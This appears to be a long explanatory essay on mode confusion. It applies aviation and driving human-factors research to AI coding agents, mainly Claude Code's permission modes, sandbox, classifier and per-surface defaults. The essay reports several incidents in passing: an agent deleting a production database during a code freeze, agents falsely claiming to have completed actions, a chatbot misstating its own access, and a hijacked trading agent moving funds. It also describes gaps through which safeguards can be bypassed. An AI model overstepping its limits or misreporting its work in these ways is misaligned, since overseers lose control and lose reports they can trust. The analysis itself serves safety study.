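# Mode confusion when the same AI agent has different powers on different surfaces

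## What mode confusion is and what an agent's surfaces are

Mode confusion occurs when someone believes a machine is in a different state from the one it is actually in. Psychologists and engineers have studied it for decades in text editors and aircraft cockpits. It now matters for AI agents, which are programs that carry out plain-language requests by editing files, running commands and using other software. Vendors sell the same agent under one name for use in several places, with different permissions in each, so the person supervising it can be wrong about what it may do at a given moment.

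Suppose a team wants Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, to show a plan before it changes anything, so they add that setting to the project's settings file. A developer opens a terminal, a window for typing commands, and asks the agent to rename a field throughout the project. The agent reads the files, writes up its proposed changes, and waits. That afternoon the developer makes a similar request in the Claude Code panel of VS Code, a widely used code editor. This time the agent starts changing files at once, even though it is the same agent working on the same project.

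The same agent can start in different modes in the terminal and the editor without any malfunction. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a terminal session can take its starting mode from the project's settings file, but the editor extension never reads its starting mode from that file. In recent versions, a conversation in the editor starts in Auto mode unless the user or the user's organization has chosen otherwise. In Auto, Anthropic writes, "Claude edits most files in your workspace without asking." A small label at the bottom of the prompt box shows the current mode.

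### The agent, its harness and its surfaces

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns that text into actions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define an AI agent as an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it more or less independently, and acts in pursuit of goals the user has set. In practice, an agent works in a loop, where the result of each step helps determine the next. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a model asked to fix failing tests runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

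The model does none of this itself. It writes a request to use a tool ("edit this file", "run this command"), and a surrounding program called the harness handles the request. The harness gives the model tools, passes it instructions, and allows its actions, blocks them or prompts for approval. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness also controls much of what the model reads. Besides messages from the operator (here, the person who directs and supervises the agent, not the company that deploys it), the harness inserts the project's instruction files and its own notices, for instance that a file has changed on disk since the model last read it. The model decides which actions to request, but the harness holds the permissions, and the model can learn what they currently are only from the text it receives and from its training.

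A surface is a place where people use an agent. Claude Code's many surfaces include the terminal, code editor extensions, a desktop app, a website that runs sessions in the cloud, a phone app, the team-chat program Slack, and the automated pipelines that test and release code. People move between surfaces as they work, and vendors want the agent to follow them. Anthropic describes each surface as tuned for a different way of working. The terminal suits scripting, the desktop app and editor extensions give up some terminal-only features in exchange for visual review of changes, and a cloud session keeps running after the user disconnects. Anthropic also promotes moving tasks between surfaces. A user can start a long task on a phone and pull it into the terminal later, or post a bug report in Slack and get back a pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting someone's acceptance.

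Anthropic also states that the loop, the tools and the capabilities "are the same everywhere you use Claude Code", and that only where it runs and how you interact with it change. That fairly describes the engine, but what the agent will do without asking also depends on the surface. Cloud sessions pre-approve file edits in every mode, so the menu there has no option for reviewing each edit. A session that runs on the developer's own machine and is controlled from the phone does have that option, but the phone app can't switch it into Auto.

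### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a system that determines what effect an input has. After someone presses Caps Lock, for example, the letter keys type capitals instead of small letters. For an agent, the input is often an English sentence, such as "rename this field", and the most important mode is the permission mode, the harness setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. Claude Code has six permission modes. In Manual, it asks before most edits and commands. In Plan, it proposes changes without making them. In Auto, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. In bypassPermissions, nearly everything runs immediately.

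The effect of a single key can also depend on the mode. Anthropic notes that Shift+Tab leaves plan mode when no approval prompt is open and approves the plan when one is. A developer who presses it to back out of plan mode just after the prompt appears approves the plan instead, and the agent starts editing.

Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, described this kind of mistake in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) as part of a general account of slips, errors in which people do something they did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, most of them everyday ones, such as a man reaching up to take off his glasses when he isn't wearing any. Mode errors take their name from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who typed the word "edit" while the system was in command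 mode destroyed the whole manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage. Norman argued that people in these cases form a sensible intention and carry it out properly but misjudge the situation, so their action would be right in the mode they assume but is wrong in the actual one. Two years later, in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, he argued that designers who know the classes of slip can build systems that make them rarer and less harmful.

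*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter by Woods and colleagues in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, describes mode error as a joint breakdown of human and machine. It requires both a user who loses track of the current configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different configurations. Both were present in the opening case. The developer lost track of a setting, but the request would have been harmless if the two surfaces had treated it the same way.

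Mode awareness protects people from mode confusion. It means knowing which mode a system is in, what it will do there, and what will change the mode. The last of these is easy to miss. Someone may know that a session is in Auto but not that the harness pauses Auto and goes back to asking the person for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in total. Approving the action it asks about resumes Auto. An administrator's setting can also take a running session out of Auto. These are indirect mode changes, which the operator did not directly command, and they are a well-known problem in cockpit research.

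Mode confusion is the mismatch defined at the start, and either a person or the model may be mistaken. It can last for hours without causing a mode error, as long as nobody acts on the false belief in a way that matters.

### Reach and review

The question "What can the agent do right now?" has two parts, reach and review. Reach is what an action can affect once it runs, which depends on the agent's tools, sandbox, network and credentials. (A sandbox limits which files, networks and machines a command can touch.) The review step is any check by a person or a second model before an action takes effect. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where permission modes determine whether the agent asks, while the sandbox and other isolation determine what an action can reach.

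An agent in a sealed container with no internet connection may have no review and very little reach, while an agent in Manual mode on a laptop logged in to a company's live systems has a lot of both. An operator can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, someone may read every prompt carefully and still approve a command that empties a live database table, because they believe the agent's credentials open only a test copy. Another operator may know exactly which folders the agent can write to but wrongly assume that something checks each edit first. In Auto, most file edits in the working directory run without a check by the classifier or a person.

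A review decision sometimes sets the reach, so review and reach are not fully separate. By default Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypassPermissions mode that retry needs no prompt. In Auto, when a sandboxed command needs the network, the classifier's approval opens the listed hosts for that one command.

Some broader evidence suggests that an agent's configuration matters as well as its model. Wang and colleagues collected 695 documented incidents from two public repositories, sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. The form of the failure changed with autonomy, including how far the harm spread and whether anyone could undo it. They conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is set up. The study covers publicized cases, and Wang and colleagues draw no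 inference from the differences in their counts. It also cannot separate the effect of the scope of an agent's actions from the effect of approval requirements, because incident reports rarely record either consistently enough, so the study used two broad bands of autonomy.

### Three things that can disagree

With an old autopilot, only the actual mode and the pilot's belief about it could disagree, because the autopilot had no belief about its mode that it could state to the crew or act on. With a language-model agent, the model's own belief about its mode can also disagree with the other two.

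"Belief" here means only what the model would answer if someone asked about its powers, and what its actions imply about them. The two can conflict. Wang and colleagues cite My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, which told a user "I do not have access to your location information" and then named the nearest McDonald's.

In one documented case, Claude Code's harness is designed not to enforce an instruction it gives the model. In a terminal session where the user has made bypassPermissions available, plan mode still instructs the model to plan without editing, but the harness does not enforce the mode's blocks. If the model attempts an edit anyway, the edit goes through without a prompt. The status bar reads "plan mode on" whether the harness enforces the blocks or the operator is relying on the model to follow the instruction.

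The model can also make an error very close to Norman's mode error. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for false beliefs in agents, includes simulated workplace tasks in which the agent has to message several colleagues in turn. Sometimes the switch to another person's chat fails, and the agent carries on as though it had worked. In a task about resetting passwords, the agent can then send one user's old password to another. The message would have been right in the chat the agent assumed it was in. A related failure is tool hallucination, in which a model tries to use, or claims to have used, a tool it does not have.

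Such claims are awkward for the operator because the model's report is often the most convenient evidence of what happened. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for failures of delegation, including false claims to have completed an action, and found at least one failure in 4,367 of them. This count is a poor guide to how often such failures happen, since people post about what annoys them. In their follow-up study of 73 experienced users, the failures that users rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

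In the opening case, the model may well have been right about its mode, with only the developer mistaken. Sometimes the model is the one mistaken, as when it declines a task that its tools would allow. It is probably worst when the operator and the model share a false belief, such as that the credentials belong to a test copy, because then neither has a reason to object.

### Rule-breaking, hijacking and inattention

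An operator who asked for a plan but finds changed files cannot tell from the files alone what went wrong. Mode confusion is one explanation, but there are others that call for different remedies.

The agent may have understood a rule and broken it. In July 2025 the coding agent of Replit, a software-hosting company, deleted a company founder's production database and then reported having done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze", as Wang and colleagues recount. The founder was right about the rule, and the agent could state it, though a confession afterward is weak evidence of whether the rule was in view when the agent ran the command. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of safety failures in coding agents, attributes such violations to agents prioritizing the main task over the user's constraint. It treats separately the cases where agents lose track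 of the system's true state over long sessions, which are much closer to mode confusion.

An agent may seem to disobey an instruction that has actually been lost from the conversation. If a developer tells Claude Code "don't push", meaning that it should not send its changes to the shared repository, the classifier in Auto mode will block pushes. The classifier doesn't store this as a rule but re-reads the instruction from the transcript at every check. When the harness condenses a long conversation to save space, the instruction can drop out, and the developer will still believe it is in force. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to add a deny rule, which the harness enforces in every mode.

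In a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them or gains direct access to its controls. The false belief that causes the damage need not be about the agent's mode. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who got into a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move 55.5 ether, about $106,200, before anybody saw the queued instructions. The owner could have known every setting of that agent and still lost the money. Mode confusion can make a hijacking worse if the owner wrongly believes that transfers need approval.

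An operator may also know the mode and see the prompt, but click "yes" without reading it. Wang and colleagues point to earlier research in which people whose job was to check automated recommendations came to accept them without proper scrutiny. One way to distinguish this from mode confusion is to ask the operator, just before the click, what the agent will do if they approve and what it would have done without asking. An inattentive operator who knows the mode can answer the second part correctly. The two problems interact, though. Anthropic recommends Auto partly for "reducing prompt fatigue", but adding a mode to reduce prompts also gives operators another mode to keep track of.

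## What research on pilots and drivers found about losing track of modes

In the text editors that gave mode errors their name, a writer who had lost track of the mode did no harm until the next keystroke, and usually saw the result at once. The flight management system in a modern airliner, by contrast, is a set of computers that can steer the aircraft and control its engines from takeoff to landing, along a route the pilots entered beforehand. It also changes modes on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when a pilot's setting would make the flight unsafe.

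Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied how pilots coped with this. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), they argue that Norman's idea of mode error no longer covered the whole problem. His mode errors are errors of commission, or wrong actions. Automation that runs for long periods and changes state by itself also allows errors of omission, in which the operator fails to step in because they haven't noticed what the system is doing. A wrong setting can go a long time without any visible effect.

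The crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990 involved both kinds of error. During the approach the pilot selected a lower altitude, which would not ordinarily have changed the mode. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously entered altitude, and within that range the selection switched it into a mode called open descent. In open descent the engines idle, the aircraft maintains its speed by descending, and the altitude limits the crew programmed no longer apply. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know he was within that range, so he had no reason to expect a new mode or to look for one. The crew noticed the mode change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

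### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots keep track of such a system by having 20 airline pilots fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with computer displays. The other six were finishing their conversion training. Each pilot flew with an instructor, who played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what happened. The researchers had collected reports of trouble from working pilots, and they built the flight so that every participant would face similar situations.

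Routine work went well. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern.

Pilots did much worse on the aborted takeoff. On this aircraft, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, moves the thrust levers to takeoff power as the aircraft starts to roll. Below 64 knots, a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the levers back, reversing the thrust and braking, but left out the disconnection. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of the 16 realized they had missed it, and two weren't sure but said they would hold the levers back by hand. The other four pilots gave the right answer immediately, though one of them thought disconnecting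 the autothrottle was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

Some of the pilots who got this wrong could describe the autothrottle's modes correctly in the debriefing, so a written exam would not have revealed the problem. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which the pilot can recite but doesn't use when it's needed.

The pilots also had trouble predicting the next mode. Five of the 20 could name both labels the display shows as the autothrottle changes modes during takeoff. Five knew the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available, and three others wrongly thought it became available when the aircraft picked up the glideslope, the radio signal that guides it down to the runway.

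Later in the flight, the experimenters cut off that glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The only sign on the pilot's main display was that some symbols disappeared, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. The researchers did not time this precisely.

Pilots also made the simpler mistake of entering a new target altitude or heading without activating a mode to reach it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, nine times in all, and two of the 14 experienced pilots did it once each. The pilots were then surprised that the aircraft didn't respond. Experience helped a lot here, but less with a similar step. Eight pilots, five of them experienced, engaged the automatic approach without first lowering the selected altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't descend.

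The experiment showed that people can be competent at the everyday use of an automated system and still have large gaps in their understanding of it, which stay hidden until something unusual happens. The pilots were often unaware of the gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterward. The experiment's numbers don't show how often pilots make such errors in service, because the participants were volunteers on one type of aircraft, several tests asked what a pilot would do instead of having them do it, and the researchers chose situations that they already knew to be difficult.

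### Looking at the mode display

Short labels on an airliner's main display show pilots which modes are active, and on Boeing aircraft a green box appears briefly around a label that has changed. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reports Boeing's finding that pilots still miss 30 to 40 percent of these changes. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which the researchers made the vertical mode change without any command from the pilot. The display showed every change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path.

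*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of a study meant to test whether pilots who lose track of modes fail to look at the mode labels or look but don't understand them. Boeing, NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois recruited 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, from two US airlines. Each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that tracked their eye movements, then took a test of their understanding. At three points during the flight, the experimenters displayed a false mode label to see whether the pilot would notice the error.

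Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published the results in 2007, and both explanations were partly right. Pilots checked basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than they checked the mode labels. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected by hand and often missed automatic changes. In other cases they looked at the label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft.

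Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a person can look at an indicator without understanding it, and can also know something without looking at its indicator. A pilot might learn of a mode change from the other pilot or infer it from how the aircraft moves. So a glance at a mode label is weak evidence that a pilot knows the mode, and a missing glance doesn't prove confusion.

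Pilots have good reason to favor the basic readings. Speed and altitude show whether the flight is going well, while the mode label mostly helps them predict what will happen next. This works as long as a wrong mode shows up in the readings early enough for the pilot to correct it.

### Two accidents

Confusion about the modes that control climb and descent is the most common kind in pilots' own reports. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) cites an MIT study that found 184 incidents of lost mode awareness in NASA's database of safety reports. Vertical navigation accounted for 74 percent of the errors. Crews choose whether to file these reports, so the figure covers only what they reported, but both accidents described here also involved this kind of confusion.

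In January 1992 Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, crashed while descending toward Strasbourg. Some aircraft let the pilot set a descent either as an angle or as a rate in feet per minute. Inagaki's Japanese text on aircraft automation, *航空機の自動化の光と影* (2018), attributes the crash to a mix-up between these two modes. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which both kinds of target share one display, and the active mode determines how the system interprets the number. On that display, "two point five degrees" and "two thousand five hundred feet" look almost the same, although they are hard to confuse in speech.

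At a ground speed of 150 knots, or about 15,200 feet a minute, an aircraft descending at an angle of 2.5 degrees loses about 660 feet a minute (15,200 times the tangent of 2.5 degrees). If the same digits mean 2,500 feet a minute instead, the aircraft descends almost four times as fast, on a slope of more than nine degrees.

The official report on the Strasbourg accident, which Rosenkrans quotes, attributes the abnormally high rate of descent to "an unintentional command on the part of the crew", who believed that a different vertical mode was active. That finding doesn't explain why they believed this. They may have forgotten to change the mode, or tried to change it and failed, but either way they didn't catch the error on the display.

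The Strasbourg accident is hard to blame on one careless crew, because a different crew had made the same mistake three and a half years earlier. In July 1988, another A320 almost landed three miles short of Gatwick airport, near London. According to MITRE, a US research organization, the crew had set up a three-degree descent path while the aircraft was in vertical speed mode.

The crash of Asiana flight 214 was mainly a case of omission. In July 2013, the Boeing 777 from Seoul crashed on a visual approach to San Francisco. The pilots had disengaged the autopilot and, according to Sofema Aviation Services' *Managing Aviation System Safety* (2025), believed the autothrottle would keep holding the target approach speed. Instead, the thrust levers stayed at idle and the aircraft slowed below a safe speed.

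In the mode called HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the levers where they are. This is better understood as a normal state than as a failure, although Sofema Aviation Services, a training company, writes that HOLD "had disengaged". Sarter and Woods describe a hold mode on the 737 that takes over at 64 knots during takeoff, where it is useful because it keeps the takeoff thrust set while letting the pilot move the levers. On an approach with the levers at idle, the same behavior means that nothing controls the speed unless the pilot does.

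According to Sofema's summary, the investigation found that the crew had misunderstood the automation and lost awareness of their situation. The summary also lists the lack of a clear warning about the mode change and inadequate monitoring by both pilots. The relative weight of these factors is debatable. A better warning might have corrected the crew's false belief, but pilots usually check airspeed far more often than mode labels, and the crew could have seen the speed falling without knowing anything about HOLD. The accident required both the pilots' knowledge of the mode and their habit of watching the speed to fail.

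### Features of design that invite confusion

When different crews make the same mistake, designers have a reason to examine the machine's design. In 1997 Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and her colleagues identified six features of automated systems that had led to mode confusion. Miller and Potts list them, and cockpit examples of each are easy to find.

| Design feature | Cockpit example | Reported by |
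|---|---|---|
| Misread displays | A descent angle and a descent rate appear on one display in nearly the same digits. | Sarter and Woods |
| Inconsistent behavior | If a 737 loses the glideslope signal above 1,500 feet, it continues its descent. Below 1,500 feet, the autopilots disengage. | Sarter and Woods |
| Indirect mode changes | Turbulence behind another aircraft took a 737 out of the mode that was steering it to its assigned heading. It ended up about 70 degrees off course. | Rosenkrans |
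| Limits on operator authority | During takeoff below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. | Sarter and Woods |
| Unintended side effects | A pull on a DC-10's speed knob could also change the autopilot's vertical mode. | Rosenkrans |
| Poor feedback | The main display of a 737 indicates a lost glideslope signal only by the absence of symbols. | Sarter and Woods |

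The stall of a DC-10 over Luxembourg in 1979 shows how a reasonable adjustment to one automatic system can have a side effect in another. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, as quoted by Rosenkrans, the captain set a speed of 320 knots and may have pulled the knob while doing so, on purpose or by accident. That would have switched the autothrottle from controlling thrust to controlling speed, which would in turn have made the autopilot stop holding airspeed and start holding a rate of climb. The engines could not sustain that climb at high altitude, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to try to maintain it.

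Some mode changes are accidental. In 2007 the captain of a DC-9 reported that his first officer had knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. Neither pilot noticed at first, because light turbulence masked the slow climb. An altitude alert sounded when the plane was 250 feet too high.

The features are often worse in combination. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, gives an example from a largely fictional flight management system based on the MD-11's manual. If the aircraft is going too fast as it descends toward an altitude where a speed limit applies, the automation levels it off, then resumes the descent once the speed has dropped to three knots below the limit. Leveling off and resuming the descent are both indirect mode changes. The pilot gets a message that the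 speed limit has been exceeded, but the mode label doesn't change. A pilot who saw the message would know that the aircraft was too fast but might not know why it had stopped descending.

The same invented system has two messages of the same form that require different responses. If the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, the display reads "ADD DRAG", and the pilot has to apply the speed brakes. If it is more than five knots too slow, the display reads "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot doesn't need to do anything, because the automation adds thrust once the speed is ten knots too low. A pilot who learned the system from the second message could easily wait for the automation to correct the speed after the first.

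Leveson's list of six features helps designers find places to look for problems, and Miller and Potts turned parts of it into mathematical statements that software can check. The list doesn't rank the features or show how often each leads to an error. Rodriguez and colleagues leave it to human factors specialists to judge whether a feature they find is dangerous. Some indirect mode changes serve a good purpose, such as keeping an aircraft from getting dangerously slow.

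Asaf Degani, a researcher who worked at NASA's Ames center, studied the problem from the operator's side. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, trace mode trouble to three sources: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and failing to predict what the next mode change will do. The Strasbourg crew misidentified the mode. The pilots who forgot to disconnect the autothrottle might well have known it was on, but did not consider what it would do when they pulled back the levers. The pilot at Bangalore did not foresee that selecting a lower altitude would change the mode.

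Degani and colleagues also note that each subsystem of a complex machine has its own mode, so the state of the whole machine is the list of all of them. Rosenkrans quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner. If there were eight in each group, a pilot could in principle meet 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, combinations. The rules of a real system exclude many of these, but the pilot has to learn those rules too.

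### Drivers

Mode confusion can happen with systems much simpler than an airliner. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a drive Degani took on a highway one rainy night. Traffic was slow, so he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. He took his foot off the pedal to slow down on the ramp, and just below 40 the cruise control started driving the car again. The car jolted forward and he lost control of it as it sped into a normally busy intersection, which was luckily empty at that hour.

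Forgetfulness was only part of the cause. Andre and Degani diagrammed the car's states and compared two of them. In one, the cruise control is switched on but has no speed set. In the other, it is engaged and the driver is overriding it with the pedal. The controls look identical in both states, and this car had no light to tell them apart. But when the driver releases the pedal, the car keeps slowing down in the first state and settles at the set speed in the second. A driver who doesn't remember pressing the button can't predict which will happen, even with perfect knowledge of how cruise control works.

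Researchers disagree about what causes mode confusion. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Leveson's group, traces it to inaccurate mental models, or operators' internal pictures of the system. If a mental model covers only the system's general rules, the cruise control case is a counterexample, because Degani knew the rules. If it also includes the system's present state, his model was inaccurate, but better instruction would not have fixed it. Miller and Potts treat misunderstanding the automation and losing track of its state as separate causes.

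Cruise control controls only speed. Cars with partial automation also steer, and may hand parts of the driving back to the person, so the driver has more to keep track of. Measuring whether drivers do keep track is difficult, and Plum, writing on drivers' awareness of driving modes, knew of no established standard method. Researchers have to infer what drivers believe from what they do, but the same behavior can fit different beliefs. A driver with both hands on the wheel may think the car is in manual mode, or may know that it is steering and not trust it. Without a common measure, error rates from different driving studies can't be compared with each other, let alone with the results for pilots.

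### What may not carry over to agents

Most people who use an AI agent have had no formal training in its modes, whereas the 14 pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment averaged more than 8,000 flying hours and had qualified on the aircraft they were flying. But pilots' training on automation was also thin. Mumaw reported that courses for pilots moving to computerized cockpits covered only the basics of the automation, with little on why a mode exists or when to use it, and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Agent users also learn on the job, so they probably have similar gaps, and more of them.

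The functions of an aircraft are also comparatively fixed. A pilot who learns what happens at 64 knots can expect the same on the next flight. An agent's vendor can change a default setting in an update, so a user who correctly remembers how the agent worked last month may now be wrong about it. Flight software changes too, and Sarter and Woods warned that airlines would have to manage those changes because differences between versions could cause difficulties for crews. Still, changing an airliner is a much slower process than changing a programming tool.

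The most important difference may be that people give agents instructions in ordinary language. Sarter and Woods noticed that pilots who entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode were treating the system like a human colleague, who would hear the new altitude and understand that they should fly to it. The flight computer could not make that inference, so the aircraft didn't respond and the pilot discovered the mistake. With an agent, the assumption is often correct, because a developer can describe the result they want and the model will usually fill in the steps. This makes agents easier to use, but it also removes a way for users to discover their mistakes. A user can go for weeks without learning that an ordinary sentence doesn't change the permission mode, because the agent has done roughly what they asked every time.

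Developers are also often under less time pressure than the crew at Bangalore, who had ten seconds. A developer can often read a proposed change for as long as they like and undo many bad edits afterward. But pilots sit in front of their instruments and have a duty to monitor them, while an agent's operator may start a task and leave. The pilots in the eye-tracking study missed mode changes even on a display directly in front of them, and an operator who has closed the window has no display to check.

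For these reasons, the percentages from the cockpit studies can't be used as estimates for agents. The mechanisms are a better guide, especially those that don't depend on flying: mode changes that nobody commanded, displays that look the same in two states, and routine success that hides gaps in the operator's knowledge.

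## What sets an agent's powers on each surface, and what changes them

An airliner's state is the list of its subsystems' modes, and an agent's state is a similar list. Operators see the permission mode most often, but what the agent can do at a given moment also depends on its tools, its permission rules, its sandbox, the network, the credentials it can use, the organization's policy and the software version. Claude Code is a useful case to study in detail because Anthropic documents all of these at length and changes many of them often.

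### The layers

An agent's powers depend on the tools its harness offers, and adding a single tool can expand them greatly. For example, Anthropic lets users connect the agent to Chrome from the VS Code extension. The agent then shares the browser's logins, so it can open any site where the user is signed in.

The permission mode sets the review step, and permission rules adjust it for particular tools or commands. An allow rule skips the prompt, an ask rule forces one, and a deny rule blocks the action in every mode. A deny rule therefore also limits reach, but imperfectly. It matches a command as written, and a differently written command can have the same effect. Rules can also stop applying while they are still in the settings file. When a session enters Auto, Claude Code drops broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, and restores them when the session leaves Auto.

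In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system limits which paths shell commands can write to, and the commands have no network access by default. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the working directory. When the sandbox's auto-allow option is on, sandboxed commands run without a prompt even in Manual mode, so the agent may run commands without asking while the status bar reads "manual mode on".

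An agent's reach also depends on its network access. A session on a laptop uses the laptop's connection, while a cloud session has an access level of None, Trusted, Full or Custom, as listed in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. Trusted, the default, allows access to servers that supply software packages and to other approved domains. None blocks only the session's own network access. GitHub traffic still goes through a separate proxy, and connectors, which link the agent to outside services, still send their traffic through Anthropic's servers.

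An agent's credentials also affect what it can do. In Auto mode on a laptop, the classifier normally lets the agent push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one. In a cloud session that Anthropic hosts, the developer's real GitHub credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the proxy accepts pushes only to the session's current working branch, so a mistaken push would do much less damage than it would from the laptop.

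An organization's policy can affect both reach and review. For instance, administrators can remove Auto or bypassPermissions. Policy settings that Anthropic's servers distribute apply in cloud sessions, but those that a company installs on its employees' laptops don't, because cloud sessions run on machines the company doesn't manage.

The software version can change any of the other layers. The VS Code extension bundles its own copy of Claude Code, separate from the one in the terminal, so one laptop can run two versions with different rules. Anthropic also changes rules on its servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, in September 2026 a cloud session could access any repository that the connected GitHub account could see. By November, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*, the agent could work in a private repository for people who connect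 through the browser only if someone had installed Anthropic's GitHub app on that repository. People who connect by sending a token from their terminal still give the agent access to everything the token can reach.

### The six permission modes

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and running read-only commands | Claude Code asks the person. |
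| acceptEdits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working directory | Claude Code asks the person. |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves if Auto is available | Claude Code normally blocks edits until the person approves a plan. |
| Auto | Reading, most edits in the working directory, and whatever the classifier approves | The classifier blocks them and gives the model a reason. |
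| dontAsk | What Manual allows, plus actions the user has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them. |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | A few still need a person, such as deleting the home directory. |

The mode names can be misleading. Besides edits, acceptEdits also accepts common file commands, including `rm`, which deletes files. In settings files, the value for Manual is `default`, although Manual is no longer the default in most sessions. The VS Code extension labels acceptEdits "Edit automatically".

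"Accept edits" also means different things in the terminal and in the cloud. In the terminal it is the `acceptEdits` mode, in which Claude Code still asks before pushing changes to the shared repository. Anthropic explains that in a cloud session the label corresponds to the `default` mode with file edits approved in advance, so the agent makes its changes and pushes a branch without stopping for approval. The agent therefore gets less review in the cloud under this label, though the limit on branches also reduces what it can change.

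### How a session gets its starting mode

A new terminal session starts in the mode set by a command-line option. If there isn't one, it uses the `defaultMode` setting in a settings file, and then the built-in default. If the resulting mode is Auto but Auto isn't available, perhaps because an administrator has turned it off, the session starts in Manual.

Several settings files can apply at once. Anthropic gives the organization's managed file the highest priority, followed by the developer's private file for the project, the project's shared file, and the developer's personal file for all projects. A managed `defaultMode` sets only the starting mode, and people can still switch to another. To rule out Auto, an administrator has to disable it with a separate setting.

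Claude Code ignores either of the two project-level files if it sets the starting mode to bypassPermissions or Auto. If the file sets bypassPermissions, the session starts in Manual. If it sets Auto, Claude Code uses the built-in default without consulting the developer's personal file. That default is now Auto, so the session starts in Auto anyway, even if the developer chose Manual in their personal file.

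That built-in default changed from asking to automatic review in 2026. During Auto's research preview, developers had to turn it on with a command-line option, and it was off by default in the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in Auto from August 14. It cited its own tests, in which Auto caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. People who had set a different default could keep it.

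The change reached users at different times. In September, sessions on Enterprise plans and on other companies' cloud platforms still started in Manual. Most people's first session after installing or upgrading to a version with the new default also started in Manual, because the program had not yet downloaded the switches that Anthropic uses to turn features on remotely. A Pro user who changed no settings could therefore find that the agent asked before each edit in the first session but not in the second. From version 2.1.283, Auto is the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, except in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, where sessions still start in Manual.

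The VS Code extension chooses its starting permission mode by checking sources in its own order, which Anthropic set out in September and which doesn't include the project's files. It first checks the VS Code setting `claudeCode.initialPermissionMode`. If that is empty, it uses the mode the developer last picked from the menu, provided it was Manual, Edit automatically or Auto. It then checks the organization's managed file and the developer's personal file, though only on some plans, and finally uses the built-in default.

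Since version 2.1.302, a scripted run with no mode set starts in Manual. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. In a terminal, Manual mode would ask the user instead. Before that version, some of these scripted runs could start in Auto, so a script that used to work may fail halfway after an update. That failure is safer than running an action without approval, but the user may not expect it.

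Cloud sessions offer only the Accept edits, Plan and Auto modes, which the user picks from a menu. If a repository's settings file names bypassPermissions or dontAsk, the cloud session silently ignores that setting and starts in the mode the menu shows.

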